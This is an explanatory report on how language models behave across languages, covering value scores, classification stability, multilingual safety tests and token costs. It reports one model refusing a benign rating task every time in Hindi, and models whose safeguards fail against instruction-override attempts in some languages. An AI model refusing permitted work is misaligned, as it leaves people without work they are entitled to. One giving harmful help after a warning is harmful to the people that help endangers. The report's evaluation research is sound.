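Baluta, who spent twelve years testing language proficiency for the US government, also compared the answers' content. When the prompt asked for emotional support, only the German answers gave the number of a crisis line. The Romanian advice on honouring a dead relative never mentioned *parastas* (a memorial service), *pomană* (alms in the dead person's name) or *coliva* (a dish of boiled wheat for the occasion). To explain neural networks, Claude used darts in German, wine tasting in Romanian and apartment prices in French.

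These observations rest on one person's reading of three answers per language to each prompt, and three English answers might also have used three different analogies. Baluta's account of the answers to the ambiguous message "They said it would be better if we didn't come" is also inconsistent. The German answers asked for more information. Baluta reports in the results section that the Spanish answers went straight to advice, but in the discussion that they set out several interpretations and asked for clarification.

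The March 2026 forum post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* asked four models to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Each model answered 20 times in each of four languages, which averages out much of the variation between repeated answers.

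Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality moved less. Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so the models did not consistently become more conservative outside English. Scores varied more between languages for the two larger models (average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points) than for the two smaller ones (4.2 for both), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

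Sonnet 4.6 gave almost every topic between 60 and 70 points, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. No other combination of model and language produced this result. The consistency rules out chance, but if every refusal came from the same Hindi translation, a single word in it could be the cause. Testing a second translation would help show whether the problem is Hindi itself or the wording. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 in June 2026, so these refusals come from an older model.

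Classification gives a stricter test, because each item has a correct label. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) asked six models to identify reports of human-rights violations in two datasets. One had 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine, and the other had 1,000 English news items, half of them about attacks on human-rights defenders. The texts stayed in their original language while the language of the instructions changed. The instructions for the Telegram posts were in English, Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese, Lingala and Burmese. For the news items, Arabic and Hindi replaced Ukrainian. The models produced 78,000 labels in total.

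Nemkova and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really report violations) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Mean F1 | Standard deviation across instruction languages | Comparisons with English that show a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 33% |
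| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.03 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.15 | 100% |

Claude and DeepSeek have steady F1 scores but shift significantly in most or all languages. The last column comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changes and checks whether more of them change in one direction than in the other. If switching from English to Russian turned 40 of 1,000 labels from yes to no and 15 from no to yes, the shift would be significant even though 945 labels stayed the same. Nemkova and colleagues consider shifts of this kind negligible in practice.

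Llama's and Mistral's judgements changed noticeably with the language of the instructions. When the instructions were in Lingala or Burmese, both models wrongly flagged more than 80% of the items that reported no violation, so a monitoring group that used them would get a great many false alarms.

Nemkova and colleagues conclude that stability depends on alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as intended, and not on size. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two unstable models are also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the paper describes all six models as instruction-tuned. The study also used only one translation of the instructions for each language, so an effect of awkward phrasing in the Burmese translation would look like an effect of the language itself.

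### Political answers and the text behind them

A language's grammar and script, and the opinions people have expressed in it, could all affect a model's judgements. The developer's influence is hard to separate from these effects. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models' ratings of political figures differ by prompt language and by the developer's region, and that these two divisions largely coincide. If a Chinese company's model prompted in Chinese differs from an American company's model prompted in English, the difference could therefore come from the language, the developer or both.

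Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared each model's Chinese and English answers blind and rated the Chinese one as more favourable 75.3% of the time, where no difference would give about 50%. Osmonbekov (2026) says researchers have found this lean in GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. When the team repeated them in 2026, every current model they tried still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese.

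The team then looked for a cause in the training text. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched material from state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text, which suggests that the models had seen the material in training.

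Waight and colleagues tested whether such text can change a model's answers by further training Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Chinese grammar and script did not change, so the content of the added documents must have caused the shift. The form of the language still affected how far the influence spread, since answers in other languages changed most where the writing system resembled Chinese.

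Results from 37 countries show a similar pattern. Where the press is less free, models answer more favourably about the government in the country's main language than in English. Where the press is freest, answers in the two languages differ little. In Good Authority, the researchers name Turkmenistan and Vietnam as examples of countries whose text contains less criticism of the government. Word structure is a poor explanation for the pro-government lean that Turkmen and Vietnamese share, because Vietnamese words hardly change form, while Turkmen chains endings together as its relative Turkish does.

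The comparison between countries is only a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses English as the baseline, and English text about Vietnam has its own slant, since much of it comes from foreign journalists and emigrants. A gap between the answers in the two languages does not show which answer is more accurate.

### Safeguards outside English

Government bodies from nine places, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, have jointly tested models' refusals. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) first described the exercise in February of that year. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi,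 Telugu and Swahili. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions, though testers used only part of it in some languages.

Native speakers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. On privacy, English was less safe than the best other language, with a rate of acceptable answers about 8% lower for one model and 14% lower for the other.

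Vij and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of having another language model judge the answers. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Errors this large could hide a real 10-point gap between two languages or create a false one. The judge's errors were often lenient, because it tended to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

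Some answers made no sense. The reply to a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama discussed the film industry and then, in English, where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Such a reply does no harm, but it doesn't show that a safeguard worked.

In a much larger analysis, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of weaker protection in 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They considered whether the models were less able in some languages, whether translators had garbled the prompts, and whether some concepts failed to carry over. Mistranslation correlated only weakly with the safety gaps and probably mattered mainly in a few extreme cases. Zhang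 and colleagues conclude that the gaps have several linked causes. The prompts were originally in English and may succeed more reliably in that language, in which case the real gap could be wider than the measured one.

Tests for the gravest risks are especially concentrated in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. These risks are that models will help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with advanced cyberattacks. Even general safety benchmarks mostly cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

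English-only tests can miss weaker safeguards in other languages. They can also underestimate what a model can supply, since some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. When protection fails outside English, it is often unclear whether the model or the filters around it failed, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing them separately. It also warns against relying on translation. The same answer may add little danger in a country with strict controls on biological materials but much more in a country without them. Because nobody can test every language in depth, the Forum suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for a second group and a minimum safety standard for the rest.

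Many of the companies concerned had already signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. One of the two commitments is to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages and cultures, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

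The promise is not binding. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues welcome it but fear it will become a box-ticking exercise unless companies publish detailed results and let independent researchers test their models. They also want tests designed around local needs. A health exam translated from English, for instance, may leave out what people in India ask about tuberculosis.

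### When a difference is a fault

In the joint government test, refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which speakers of those languages would find impolite. A Japanese refusal that expresses understanding and then suggests a legal alternative serves the same purpose as a blunt English one, provided the reader recognises it as a refusal. The argument for letting tone vary is that people judge an answer by the manners of their own language, so a model with one fixed tone would sound rude in some languages or evasive in others. Anthropic accepts that some of the variation in Claude's values may reflect such norms.

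The argument against such differences depends on how people use the answer. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. If the Hindi answer makes the same objections more kindly, the difference is only one of politeness. If it leaves out the objection that the rent is higher than the likely income, the Hindi speaker could lose their savings. Differences are even harder to justify in classification. Whether a Telegram post reports the killing of civilians does not depend on the language of the instructions, so if the label changes with that language, at least one of the labels is wrong.

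Giving everyone the same answer can also be a fault. Advice on mourning that leaves out *parastas* and *coliva* is correct but less useful to a Romanian Orthodox family. The law also varies by country. Canadian reviewers in the joint test pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request to copy it does not test misuse there.

However, language is only a rough guide to who is asking. Claude's German answers give a crisis line in Germany, but a reader in Vienna needs a different one. Arabic speakers disagree about abortion, and a model that lowers its rating whenever the prompt is in Arabic treats them as if they all held one opinion. Baluta similarly worries that the darts and the wine tasting may reflect stereotypes more than what German and Romanian speakers find familiar.

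Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values Claude should express but does not specify how they should vary between languages, and the company does not yet know what variation speakers want. Asking speakers would help more with tone than with content. Most Hindi speakers might prefer gentler feedback, for example, but still want it to mention the rent.

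## Why does the same text need more tokens in some languages, and what follows?

The same text often needs many more tokens in Hindi than in English, mainly because most token vocabularies come largely from English text. Companies charge for commercial models by the token, and a context window holds a fixed number of tokens, so Hindi users often pay more for the same text and can fit less of it in the window. These effects are easy to calculate, but it is much harder to establish whether the extra tokens also make the answers worse.

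### Fertility, premium and the Gini measure

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokeniser produces per word:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

The tokenisation premium compares a text with its English translation:

premium = number of tokens in the language / number of tokens in the English version

The English sentence *The boy ate bread* translates into Hindi as *laṛke ne roṭī khāī* (written in Devanagari) and into Vietnamese as *Cậu bé đã ăn bánh mì*. A hypothetical tokeniser keeps every English word and every Vietnamese syllable whole but splits Hindi into single characters, and it attaches each space to the token after it.

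| Language | Words | Tokens | Fertility | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Vietnamese | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If a program treats every Vietnamese syllable as a word, the word count rises to six and fertility falls to 1.0. The premium stays at 1.5 because it doesn't depend on where words begin and end, but calculating it requires parallel text.

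Some studies, including *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), divide one language's fertility (tokens per word) by another's and call the result a premium. This can mislead when the languages differ in how much meaning a word carries. Suppose a tokeniser splits Turkish *evlerinizden* into four tokens but keeps each of the three words in "from your houses" whole. The Turkish needs about 1.33 times as many tokens as the English, but its fertility is four times as high. Somide's figures may therefore overstate how many extra tokens are needed for languages with long words, such as Zulu.

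A single sentence can't represent a whole language, so researchers count tokens across many sentences. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, used 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations. Under the tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, the average sentence has about 26 tokens in English and 41 in Hindi, so Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English.

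To summarise many languages in one number, researchers can borrow the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, defines it for tokenisers as

Gini = sum over all pairs (*i*, *j*) of |*cᵢ* − *cⱼ*| / (2 × *n*² × mean cost)

where *cᵢ* is the number of tokens per line of parallel text in language *i*, and *n* is the number of languages. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. A value of 0 means that every language needs the same number of tokens, and values near 1 mean extreme inequality. Dividing all the costs by the English cost leaves the result unchanged, so premiums work just as well.

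In one comparison, GPT-4o's tokeniser has premiums of 1 for English, 1.59 for Hindi and 1.50 for Vietnamese. The differences between each pair of premiums add up to 1.18, or 2.36 when each is counted twice. The mean premium is 1.36, so the Gini is 2.36 / (2 × 9 × 1.36), or about 0.10. GPT-4's older tokeniser, with premiums of 1, 4.83 and 2.47, has a Gini of about 0.31. A tokeniser that needs the same number of tokens in every language has a Gini of 0 even if that number is high, so a low Gini does not mean that a tokeniser is efficient.

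### Premiums under different tokenisers

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages*, found that the same text could need up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Even languages with plenty of digital text needed more tokens than English under GPT-4's tokeniser, about 1.6 times as many for Italian and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian.

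Newer tokenisers have larger vocabularies, and most split Hindi into far fewer tokens. The table combines measurements by Arimbur and colleagues with two other sets from 2026. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) used 997 of the FLORES-200 sentences, and *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used translated news.

| Tokeniser | Hindi | Vietnamese | Measured by |
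|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 7.51 | 4.60 | Churchill and Skiena |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4.83 | 2.47 | Churchill and Skiena |
| GPT-4o (also GPT-5) | 1.59 | 1.50 | Churchill and Skiena |
| Llama 3 | 2.56 | 1.40 | Churchill and Skiena |
| Qwen3 | 4.56 | not reported | Serval |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 2.90 | not reported | Serval |
| Mistral's Tekken | 1.84 | not reported | Serval |
| Gemma 3 | 1.34 | not reported | Serval |
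| Sarvam 105B | 1.31 | not reported | Arimbur and colleagues |

Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages. The three Hindi figures for GPT-4o's tokeniser are 1.57, 1.59 and 1.61. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because the studies used different texts.

In the newer models, the choice of tokeniser matters more for Hindi than for Vietnamese. Llama 3's tokeniser is slightly better than GPT-4o's for Vietnamese but much worse for Hindi. Standard tokenisers don't join Vietnamese syllables across spaces, so the six syllables of the example sentence need at least six tokens, however large the vocabulary. If each of the four English words takes one token, the Vietnamese premium is at least 1.5.

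A premium also depends on how many tokens the tokeniser uses for English. Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam model, has a Hindi premium of only 1.14, but it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English text. Arimbur and colleagues therefore also divided its Hindi count by GPT-4o's English count, which gives 1.33. Serval found a larger difference in English counts: Claude's current tokeniser split a test text into 84,000 tokens, while other companies' tokenisers used 52,000 to 54,000. Claude's French premium of 1.45 is unremarkable, but the French version of the text took 122,000 tokens, compared with 71,000 under Tekken. The price of processing a whole document is therefore a better basis for choosing between companies than the price per token.

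Very low premiums can be a sign of lost text. In Churchill and Skiena's comparison, Google's T5 from 2019 needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, probably because it replaces long stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token that preserves none of the text. Churchill and Skiena suggest instead that T5's vocabulary included many Chinese characters, but common Chinese characters take three bytes each, and their own count shows only ten three-byte characters in the vocabulary.

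The largest premiums are in languages that the tokeniser's vocabulary hardly covers. Shan, a language of Myanmar, has a premium of 19 under the tokeniser shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 8.1 under GPT-4o's. For Santali, which is spoken in eastern India and written in its own Ol Chiki script, the premium rose slightly from 12.8 under GPT-4's tokeniser to 13.7 under GPT-4o's, but it is 1.8 under Sarvam's.

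*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a similar spread for Bengali in 120 short texts that help beginners find errors in Python programs. The premium was 1.56 under GPT-4o's tokeniser but about 4.5 under those of Qwen2.5 and the original Mistral 7B. The translators kept error names such as *TypeError* in English, which lowers the premium. Under GPT-4o's tokeniser, the short explanations had a premium of 1.55 overall and 1.79 where at least three quarters of the letters were Bengali.

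### Why script is only part of the reason

Most of the worst cases use scripts other than Latin, so script looks like the cause. Bambara, a West African language, is written in two scripts, which allows a direct comparison of the same content. Under GPT-5's tokeniser, Somide's figure for Bambara is 1.98 in Latin letters and 8.92 in the N'Ko script.

A language written in Latin letters can still have a high token premium. Roy and colleagues measured a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba under GPT-4o's tokeniser, higher than for Hindi (1.72) or Bengali. Yoruba spelling puts accents over vowels to mark tone and dots under some letters, and a vocabulary built from little Yoruba text contains few of the resulting sequences. The 2.37 figure is approximate because the Yoruba texts are machine translations that no Yoruba speaker validated. Arimbur and colleagues used professional translations for Mizo, a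 language of north-east India also written in Latin letters, and found premiums between 1.8 and 2.1 under every tokeniser they tried.

The effect of script on token count also depends on the tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues compared Hindi text with the same text spelled in Latin letters by native speakers. The Latin version needed only 40% as many tokens under GPT-4's tokeniser, but 8% more under GPT-4o's and 23% more under Sarvam's. The most important factor seems to be how much text in each script was used to build the tokeniser's vocabulary.

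Serval tested this directly for French by building tokenisers with the same method, vocabulary size and amount of text, varying only the proportions of French and English. With no French in the mix, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the same text in English. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17, although neither French grammar nor the alphabet had changed. With the most French-heavy mix, it was about 0.75, so English needed more tokens than French.

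Part of a premium can also come from the length of the translation. Serval splits the French figure for GPT-4o's tokeniser into two factors:

premium = (French characters / English characters) × (French tokens per character / English tokens per character) = 1.18 × 1.15 = 1.36

The French news text was 18% longer, so it would have needed more tokens even if the tokeniser had compressed the two languages equally well. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of text length from the effect of the tokeniser, because a tokeniser can assign a single token to a long French sequence.

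### What a premium of 2 costs

Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens in English and 2,000 in another language. The table uses GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens and its context window of 128,000 tokens.

| | English | Language with a premium of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of sending the document | $0.0025 | $0.005 |
| Copies of the document that fit in the context window | 128 | 64 |
| Pairs of tokens that attention compares | 500,500 | 2,001,000 |
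| Tokens that the rest of the model processes | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Besides costing more, a reply with more tokens takes longer, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. At the same speed, twice as many tokens take twice as long.

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer-service chatbot running on GPT-4o. It handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. The estimate is about 56,600 rupees in English and 89,100 in Hindi. This assumes that the customer and the chatbot both write in Hindi, and that the token premium for FLORES-200 sentences also applies to customer service. Keeping the chatbot's fixed instructions in English would narrow the gap. The choice of model can affect the bill more than the language does, since the English service costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B.

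Price can rise faster than the number of tokens when a company charges a higher rate for long requests. Serval reports that Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a request has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 when it has more. A document that takes 150,000 tokens in English costs $0.30. In a language with a premium of 2, the same document takes 300,000 tokens, so the higher rate applies and it costs $1.20, four times as much.

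Attention is the part of the model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In standard attention, a text of *n* tokens involves *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the tokens roughly quadruples this work. The rest of the model does the same amount of work for every token, so its work only doubles. If attention accounts for 10% of the computation for the English text, doubling the tokens increases the total by a factor of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.2. If it accounts for 50%, the factor is 3. Attention takes a larger share in longer texts, though many models limit it by comparing only nearby tokens in some layers.

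Doubling the number of tokens usually roughly doubles the cost of training a model, because developers usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, and twice as many tokens fill twice as many sequences. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that the cost quadruples, and estimates that a model that costs $105 million to train in English would cost $420 million in a language with twice the fertility. Quadrupling applies only to the cost of attention over texts that become twice as long.

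### Do languages with more tokens get worse answers?

Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam that professional translators put into 16 African languages. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded, in five subjects. The models scored 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English on average. For the ten models whose tokenisers were available, the study fitted a straight line for each combination of model and subject:

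accuracy = *a* + *b* × fertility

A negative *b* means accuracy falls as fertility rises. For Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, *a* was 0.953 and *b* was −0.185. The line predicts 58% accuracy in a language with two tokens per word and 40% in one with three.

All 50 slopes were negative. Of these, 24 were statistically significant, and in those regressions fertility accounted for 24 to 52% of the variation in accuracy between languages. Only 12 slopes stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests, none of them in the global facts subject. The consistent direction is weaker evidence than 50 separate studies would be, because every regression uses the same few languages. If Wolof is hard for every model and happens to have high fertility, it makes all the slopes more negative.

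The main objection is that training data could explain the pattern. A language that is rare in the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary gets split into short tokens, and it is usually rare in the model's training text too. It would then have high fertility (many tokens per word) and get poor answers even if the tokens themselves did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have separated the effect of tokenization from that of training data.

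Their own results include a comparison between two models with the same tokeniser, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. R1 was trained to reason at length before answering. The gap between English and the African languages was 34 points for V3 and 23 for R1. Different training therefore removed about a third of the gap without changing how the questions were split into tokens.

Somide compared 15 African languages using published scores for GPT-4o and found almost no correlation (0.04) between premium and accuracy. Amharic, in the Ethiopic script, had a premium of 7.36 and an average accuracy of 59%, while Wolof had a premium of 1.52 and an accuracy of 37%. Somide attributes the difference in accuracy to Amharic having more training data. This conflicts little with Lundin and colleagues' results, since GPT-4o had a significant slope in only one of their five subjects. Extra tokens could still be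 harmful, because differences in training data could offset their effect and hide it.

### The same sentence in an old and a modern spelling

Comparing old texts with their modern versions keeps the language and content nearly the same. Levchenko (2026), in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, paired 374 sentences from eighteenth-century Russian books and 732 from seventeenth-century Italian books with modern versions. The Russian books use letters that Russian has since dropped, and the Italian books use a long *s* (ſ) in many words.

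The old Russian needed 36% more tokens than the modern version under OpenAI's tokeniser and 25% more under Qwen2.5's. The old Italian needed 27.5% more than the modern version under OpenAI's. Levchenko then used perplexity to measure how well a small Qwen2.5 model predicted each text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the text's tokens higher probability. It was 1.25 times as high for the old Russian as for the modern version, but 2.42 times as high for the old Italian. Similar increases in tokens therefore came with very different increases in difficulty. Levchenko attributes most of the Italian difficulty to archaic words and Latin-influenced sentences. The modern Italian may also have been unusually easy to predict because GPT-5-mini wrote it.

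However, an average per token can hide part of the increase in total surprise. If the old Russian sentence has 25% more tokens and each is at least as surprising as before, the total rises by at least 25%. The reported averages suggest a total increase of roughly 30% for Russian and 55% for Italian, using OpenAI's token count for the Italian. The contrast remains but is smaller than the perplexities suggest.

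The same arithmetic may help explain a puzzling result from Levchenko. Replacing only the long *s* in the hardest Italian book should have made the text easier to predict, since that letter caused most of the extra tokens, but perplexity rose from 175 to 194. Levchenko suggests that the combination of modern spelling and archaic words disrupts the model's predictions. Another possible reason is that the replacement spreads the surprise over fewer tokens, which can raise the average even if the total falls.

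### Changing only how the text is split

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) changed the token boundaries in a text without changing its characters. A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same word. If it contains *lo*, *low*, *es*, *est* and the single letters, *lowest* can be split as *low-est*, *lo-w-est* or *l-o-w-e-s-t*. A tokeniser always produces the same split, called the canonical split, and the model sees hardly any others in training.

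Ghosh and Jyothi tested three models in 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics and reading comprehension. They compared the canonical token split with random splits and character-by-character splits. The losses below are percentages of each model's usual score.

| Model | Average score, canonical split | Loss with random splits | Loss when split by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 24% | 41% |
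| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 10% | 21% |

Performance fell comparatively little in English and tended to fall more in languages that the tokeniser already splits finely. Random splits usually contain more tokens than the canonical split, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task with splits whose token counts were within 5% of the canonical one. Most of the loss remained. Unfamiliar boundaries can therefore harm a model's answers even when the number of tokens hardly changes.

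This shows that the way text is split affects a trained model, but not that Hindi's usual split gives Hindi speakers worse answers. The model was trained on that split throughout, though it may be fine-grained, whereas a random split is new to the model in any language. The study's main comparison also leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters.

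A fairer test would train each model from the start with a different tokeniser, so that every model learns from its own splits. Meister did this with 29 tokenisers, using models of 1.27 billion parameters and the same training text. Neither average fertility nor the Gini reliably predicted how well the models handled text in the 31 languages they had trained on. Their correlations with prediction error were 0.22 and 0.18, too weak to rule out chance. How evenly a tokeniser used its vocabulary was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.80. The number of lines of text per token, a measure closely related to fertility, had a correlation of −0.51, so shorter encodings went with somewhat better prediction. That correlation just missed statistical significance when Meister measured the tokenisers on different text.

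These figures are averages over languages, so a gain in English could cancel a loss in Hindi. The models were also too small to answer the study's multilingual reading questions better than chance. So the experiment can show how tokenisers affect text prediction, but not how much the answers a Hindi speaker gets would improve if Hindi needed fewer tokens.

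## How can a model's skill in two languages be compared fairly?

Researchers compare a model's skill across languages mainly by measuring how well it predicts text in each language, or by giving it the same exam in each and counting the right answers. Both methods can favour a language for reasons unrelated to skill. Prediction scores depend on how many tokens, characters and bytes a sentence takes, and exam scores depend on the translation, the choice of questions and the marking.

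### Four ways to score prediction

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The less probable the token that actually follows, the greater the model's surprise, which researchers can measure in bits:

surprise of a token = −log₂ P(token, given the tokens before it)

A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 costs 6 bits. The sum over a whole sentence is the sentence-level negative log-likelihood, or total surprise. Three other common scores divide this total by a measure of length:

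sentence-level negative log-likelihood = sum of the surprise of all tokens

perplexity = 2^(total surprise / number of tokens)

bits per character = total surprise / number of characters

bits per byte = total surprise / number of bytes

Lower is better for all four. A perplexity of 64 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

Suppose an English sentence and its Hindi translation each have a total surprisal of 60 bits under a model, but the tokeniser splits the English into 10 tokens and the Hindi into 20.

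| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Tokens | 10 | 20 |
| Characters | 50 | 50 |
| Bytes | 50 | 130 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 8 |
| Bits per character | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bits per byte | 1.2 | 0.46 |

Perplexity makes the model look far better at Hindi, but only because the same 60 bits are spread over twice as many tokens. Bits per byte also favours Hindi, since most Devanagari characters take three bytes. Bits per character happens to give these two sentences similar scores, but it makes the model look worse at Chinese, which needs far fewer characters. A Chinese translation with 15 characters and the same 60 bits would score 4.0 bits per character.

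Perplexity is still useful for comparing two models that share a tokeniser on the same text. Bits per byte and bits per character also work for models with different tokenisers, provided the text is the same and in one language.

### Fifty models trained on the same content

*Apples to Apples?* (August 2026) tests how much these biases affect real rankings. It uses 50 small models built like GPT-2, each trained on a single language. The models cover ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish) and five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. The training texts, mostly film and television subtitles, are translations of one another, so every language has the same content. The English text has about 19 million words.

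The study scored every model on parallel sentences and checked whether text length predicted the ranking. The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative value means longer text went with a better score.

| Score | Measure of length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence-level negative log-likelihood | characters | −0.38 (not significant) |
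| Sentence-level negative log-likelihood | tokens | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Sentence-level negative log-likelihood | bytes | 0.14 (not significant) |

Chinese ranked last by bits per byte and bits per character. The models with the smallest vocabularies ranked best by perplexity, regardless of language, because a small vocabulary splits text into more tokens. Six larger models, trained on about 400 million English words or the equivalent in Arabic or Chinese, showed the same patterns.

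The results for total surprise are less conclusive than they look in the table. With ten languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so −0.38 could still reflect a moderate link with length. A score can also be unrelated to length and still rank languages wrongly. Checking for that requires models whose real order of skill is roughly known.

BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, suits this purpose because its developers published its training mix, which was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese, less than 1% Arabic and 0% Russian. If more training text leads to better prediction, Russian should come last. But perplexity ranked Russian first, and bits per byte and bits per character both ranked Chinese last. Only total surprise gave the order expected from the training data.

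The original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English, is an even clearer case. *Apples to Apples?* compares GPT-2's prediction scores with its results on a test in which the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. Total surprise is in nats here, which use the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Language | Perplexity | Total surprise per sentence (nats) | Grammar test |
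|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 | 97% |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 | 54% |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 | 50% |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 | 43% |

GPT-2 has its lowest perplexity in Russian, even though it does worse than chance on Russian grammar. The figures imply about 110 tokens per Russian sentence and 25 per English one. Many of the Russian tokens are probably single letters or parts of letters. Once the text is clearly in Cyrillic, only a few dozen letters can plausibly come next, so each is fairly easy to predict even for a model that has learned no Russian words. Total surprise correctly ranks English far ahead. The order of the other three languages means little, because GPT-2 has learned hardly anything of them.

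### Can another wording reverse the ranking?

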